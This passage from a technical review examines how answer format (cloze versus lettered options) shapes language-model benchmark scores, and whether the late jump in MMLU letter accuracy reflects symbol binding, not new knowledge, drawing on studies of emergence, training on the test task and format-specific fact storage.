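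One of the winning teams, Shaikespear, compared ordinary cloze accuracy with the length-adjusted probability of the right answer on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy scored 0.75 overall, and the probability measure scored 0.63. Most of the difference came from scientific compliance, which fell from 0.54 to 0.37. This drop would be expected if the probability measure partly rewards fluency.

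The other two winning teams kept the wrong answers in the calculation. Noor subtracted the log probability of the most likely wrong answer from that of the right one and got much smoother curves than with accuracy. Morai subtracted the average over the wrong answers, which scored 0.72, and then raised the score to 0.80 by keeping only the half of the questions where the probability of the right answer had risen most during training. Choosing questions because their curves rise makes a rising total almost certain, so part of that gain is weak evidence of the questions' quality. The organisers did withhold some checkpoints from participants to limit overfitting.

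TII reports that model rankings at 200 billion training tokens largely held through one trillion tokens on cloze MMLU and ARC-Easy, though not for every pair of models. This is encouraging for developers who want to choose a design early, but it only compares early cloze results with later cloze results. It does not establish that the early leader will also score higher with letter answers once both models have learned symbol binding, and the comparison of Falcon-7B with StableLM2-1.6B is a reason to doubt that it always will.

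### Does the kind of question decide the better format?

Results on HellaSwag and WinoGrande suggest that the better format depends on the task as well as the model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Models Know Models Best* on 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, half base and half instruction-tuned. With no solved examples, average scores were higher with letters on ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 23.5 to 36.3 points. They were higher with cloze on HellaSwag (70.8% against 34.4%), PIQA (78.0% against 60.3%) and WinoGrande (65.6% against 58.1%). The researchers conclude that letters suit questions that require comparing the options, while cloze suits tasks that ask for a natural continuation.

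Their detailed results make the division much less neat. Adding five solved examples can reverse which format is better:

| Model and benchmark | Letters, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Letters, 5 examples | Cloze, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HellaSwag | 29.2 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 42.3 | 34.1 | 33.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ARC-Easy | 67.4 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 68.8 |

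With one example in the prompt, Qwen3-8B-Base's HellaSwag score with letter answers rose from 29.2% to 84.5%. Its low score without examples probably came more from an unfamiliar prompt than from a mismatch between letter answers and continuation tasks. Examples made Llama-3.2-1B's letter answers worse. Lee and colleagues chose their examples at random and, unlike OLMES, did not balance the letters of the correct answers, which may have biased a weak model toward particular letters. The choice of format therefore depends on the model and the prompt as well as the kind of task.

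Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. When it learned from rules the researchers had written, it usually did worse than using the better format for the whole benchmark. When it learned from the models' successes and failures, it beat the better format by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA.

These gains may not be real. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the position of the right answer, the classifier can exploit the model's bias toward one letter. Llama-3.2-1B scores 49.1% on PIQA by letter, about what it would get by always giving the same letter. A classifier given the right position could choose the letter format whenever that letter is correct, and cloze for the rest. With a cloze accuracy of 76.7%, this would give about 50% + 50% × 76.7%, or 88%,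 and the reported result is 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72%, and the reported result is 71.8%. Until someone repeats the experiment without that input, the results offer little support for choosing the format question by question.

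## Whether a late jump in letter scores shows a new ability

Small models' letter scores on MMLU stay near chance (25%), while large models score well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists this as an example of an emergent ability, defined as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores for such abilities typically stay at chance up to some scale and then climb, so the climb can't be predicted from the small models' results.

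Wei and colleagues measure scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that only models above some threshold of scale can answer knowledge questions across many subjects.

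Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a smooth improvement can look like a jump. The jump disappears under a continuous metric.

On MMLU, however, the jump remains under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the probabilities given to the options. All three improved suddenly once the model's training loss fell below a certain value.

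Symbol binding offers an explanation. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75,

however much it knows about the subject. Both accuracy and the Brier score depend on the probabilities of the letters, so knowledge can grow for a long time without affecting either.

### The format argument

This suggests a different account of the MMLU jump:

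1. A correct letter requires both knowledge of the subject and symbol binding.
2. Symbol binding arrives abruptly.
3. Knowledge, as measured by cloze, grows gradually.
4. A sudden rise in letter scores can therefore mark the arrival of symbol binding and not of knowledge.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let k be the share of questions on which a model selects the right option, and b the share on which it can name the option it selected. If it guesses on the rest, and b is unrelated to k, then

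letter accuracy = 25% + b × (k − 25%).

If k rises from 40% to 42% while b rises from 0 to 1, letter accuracy jumps from 25% to 42%, but only two of those 17 points come from knowledge.

The tuning experiments by Bunn and colleagues support the first premise, and OLMo's sudden success on the Colors task supports the second. The third also has support from outside Ai2. In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) trained an existing 1.6-billion-parameter model further on Arabic text. Its cloze score on an Arabic counterpart of MMLU rose steadily, but it remained unable to answer by letter.

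The simple model doesn't account for the fact that listing the options can help a language model select the right one, for example by letting it rule out wrong ones. k can therefore exceed cloze accuracy, as it apparently did late in OLMo-7B-0424's training. This means the format argument explains why letter scores rise above chance better than it explains how high they rise.

### Training on the test task

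Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) provide the broadest evidence for the argument in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on material that resembles the benchmark's tasks but doesn't include the test questions. They compared 56 base models from 2021 to 2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

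The researchers fitted this equation to the models' scores:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is training compute, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above chance, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. On MMLU, θ was about 7 percentage points.

The researchers then tuned every model on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions. The newer models' lead vanished, with an estimated θ of −0.5 points, not significantly different from zero. The estimate stayed close to zero, at +0.5 points, when the researchers gave the newer models an advantage by picking the best learning rate for each.

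The researchers also changed the question format without tuning the models. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in cloze format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. When they ran MMLU in cloze format, the newer models no longer had a significant lead.

Whether scores jumped also depended on the format. Scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag showed no emergence with cloze answers, but with letter answers they stayed near chance and then rose sharply between about 10²² and 10²³ operations, even when measured by the Brier score. This is the most direct evidence for the format argument, because the models and questions were the same and only the format changed.

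Newer models do not score higher than older ones on cloze questions, but this is weak evidence that they know no more. Cloze scoring shrinks the differences between good models, so it could hide a modest gain in knowledge.

As they tuned the older models, the researchers also tracked how much compute a model needed to score above chance on MMLU. Before tuning, it needed about 10²² operations, the scale of Pythia-6.9B. After tuning on 64,000 examples, it needed about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia-410M, which is roughly 17 times less compute. Scores also became easier to predict. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before tuning and 95% after it. Wei and colleagues had already warned that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed and can fall with better training data.

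### Did tuning teach the format or the subject?

The tuning questions came from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, so some of the improvement on MMLU may come from the facts and reasoning practice they contain, as well as from the lettered format.

The questions are probably too few for their content to explain most of the gain. They amount to about 30 million tokens, or 0.01% of the 300 billion on which the Pythia models trained, although exam questions are far more relevant to MMLU than ordinary web text. The results without tuning are stronger evidence against the objection, because they show the same dependence on format in models that never saw these questions.

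Alyafeai and colleagues tuned their Arabic model once with synthetic multiple-choice questions and once without, then compared the two versions by cloze. On the Arabic counterpart of MMLU, tuning without the questions raised the score from 41.1% to 45.1%. Including them raised it only to 45.5%, a difference that could be noise. Tuning can evidently improve cloze scores, but the multiple-choice questions contributed little to the improvement here.

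A cleaner experiment would be to tune one copy of a model on lettered questions and another on the same questions and answers written as plain text. Both copies would see the same content, so any difference in their MMLU letter scores would have to come from the format.

On MMLU Pro, tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19%, to 2.4 points, and the lead remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the answer labels were the reason, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and most of the tuning questions had four. When they randomly removed six wrong options from each question, the lead after tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This is consistent with a binding skill tied to particular labels, but the 1.6-point lead could also include a real improvement in knowledge or reasoning.

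### What determines when the jump comes

If letter scores depended mainly on training compute, models should start scoring above chance at similar amounts of compute. The table pairs letter scores on MMLU with training compute estimated from each model's size and number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²² operations) | MMLU by letter (%) |
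|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2-1.6B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 40.4 |
| SmolLM2, partway through training | 1.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 29.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 28.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 7 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 52.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 28.3 |

StableLM2-1.6B scores far above chance, while OLMo-7B scores barely above chance with more than five times the compute. Training data is a likely reason. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, StableLM2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like tasks such as question answering, and OLMo-7B-0424's pretraining included instruction data. These models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the table whether such data caused the higher scores.

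SmolLM2, from the company Hugging Face, shows how late the rise can come in a small model. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, trained it on 11 trillion tokens and reported its scores at the end of each training stage:

| Tokens seen (trillions) | MMLU by letter (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29.6 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 38.0 | 60.1 |
| 10 | 42.5 | 58.7 |
| 11 | 48.9 | 61.0 |

MMLU letter scores rose by 19 points while ARC scores, apparently measured by cloze, hardly moved. Cloze scores on MMLU also seemed to level off. We would expect this pattern under the format argument if the model had most of the relevant knowledge by 6 trillion tokens. But the rise took several trillion tokens, making it much more gradual than the change on the Colors task. The model may have slowly extended binding from easy questions to hard ones, or it may have been improving at something else that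 cloze does not measure, such as comparing options.

The cause of SmolLM2's rise is uncertain because the developers changed the training data at 6 trillion tokens, adding mathematics and doubling the share of code. They later raised the share of DCLM, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on instruction-following data and popular explanations from Reddit. In short trials, more DCLM slightly improved letter scores on MMLU. This is evidence that the data mixture affects these scores, but the gain was too small to account for the 19-point rise.

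In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) describe a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their budget of about 2.6 trillion training tokens was well short of the point where SmolLM2's letter scores rose sharply. They concluded from SmolLM2's curves that small models struggle with the format more than with the knowledge. Instead of waiting for the skill to appear during pretraining, they then added about 380,000 synthetic multiple-choice questions to the tuning data, varying the labels and the form of the answers.

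They wrote these questions only from documents that the model had already seen in pretraining, mainly to avoid encouraging it to make things up. The questions are therefore less likely to have taught it new facts, though they could have strengthened its knowledge of old ones. The finished model scored 46.4% on MMLU, but the questions made up only about 16% of the tuning data, so we can't tell from this score how much they contributed.

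Podolskiy and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of other small models. Tuning raised letter scores considerably for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, but made little or no difference for models with more than 10 trillion tokens of pretraining. They infer that those models had already learned to answer by letter during their long pretraining.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments show that multiple-choice practice after pretraining can move the jump to much smaller models. Similar material in pretraining may also explain the newer models' early success, but this is an inference, since most developers do not publish their data. In support of it, a classifier given only a model's compute and MMLU score could tell newer models from older ones with 64.6% accuracy. After the researchers tuned the older models, this fell to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.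 But similar scores can have different causes, and 56 models are few for such a test.

### Does a model store a fact once?

The format argument rests on the assumption that a model either has or lacks a piece of knowledge, regardless of the question format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva tested this assumption on checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B (*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, 2026). They asked for each of 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in six ways, with ten wordings for each way. Their multiple-choice questions labelled the options with numbers, so the results may not apply exactly to letters.

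They count a fact as known in a format if the right answer's probability, averaged over the wordings, is high enough after an adjustment for guessing:

(probability − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level) > 0.6

To count as knowing a fact, the model must give the correct answer a probability above 60% in sentence completion, where the chance level is effectively zero, above 70% with four options, and above 80% in true-or-false judgements. This is stricter than accuracy, since an option with a probability of 40% can still rank first. A format counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model knows at least 25% of the facts in that format.

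By this standard, completion emerged at 70,000 training steps, open questions at 85,000 and multiple choice at 99,000. True-or-false judgements emerged only in a later stage of training on long texts. This order fits the format argument, since the model could produce facts before it could pick them from a numbered list. But the checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so multiple choice emerged only two checkpoints after completion.

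Elhelo and colleagues then reasoned that if a model has a single shared store of facts, a fact it knows in one format should also be available in a second format once that format has emerged. For example, if the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at 70,000 steps, it should also pick Paris from a list by 99,000. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that they could test. The failure rate was similar when they changed the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

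Multiple choice did better than any other format. Of 148 facts that the model already knew in another format, 72.3% were available in multiple choice by the predicted checkpoint, compared with 31.9% for completion. The other 41 facts appeared late or never. This result is fairly favourable to the format argument, which depends on facts carrying over to multiple choice, not from it. Elhelo and colleagues add that a fact appearing on time does not prove shared storage, because the model could have learned it separately in both formats.

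Some failures can be explained without separate stores of knowledge. A model that vaguely associates France with Paris may be able to choose Paris over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia but not produce the name unprompted. This would explain why facts that first appeared in multiple choice seldom carried over to completion. It does not explain why a model would fail a multiple-choice question about a fact it can already produce.

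The researchers also tested whether fully trained models store the same fact separately for each format, by searching for small sets of attention heads and MLP units that a model needs for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set for a country's official language reduced accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

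If a model's ability to use a fact depends partly on format, cloze does not measure exactly the knowledge that letter questions require. Letter scores could then rise partly because individual facts become usable in that format one by one, as well as because the model learns the general skill of naming an option. The simple equation above leaves this out because it assumes that a single value of k describes what the model knows.

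### Binding as an emergent ability

A defender of emergence can accept the format argument and reply that symbol binding is an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Symbol binding fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence well. Of the three sizes of Chinchilla that Lieberum and colleagues tested, only the largest had it. On this view, the late jump in letter scores still shows a new ability, but that ability is symbol binding rather than knowledge.

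Wei and colleagues suggested from the MMLU curve that broad knowledge questions might require a very large model. That suggestion loses much of its support if a small model can answer many of these questions by cloze, or by letter after some practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed emergence survives a change of metric and a change of prompt. The MMLU jump remains when the metric changes but largely disappears when the prompt does.

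It is less clear how abrupt binding itself is. On the Colors task, OLMo's accuracy jumped, but the correct letter's probability lead kept growing long afterwards. So Schaeffer and colleagues' point about metrics may apply at least partly to the Colors result too.

Some abrupt gains in ability still appear under a continuous metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers for training. The models' results on longer sums fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even with a continuous measure of error. The Colors result comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show whether OLMo would gain the skill at the same point, or as suddenly, with another seed.
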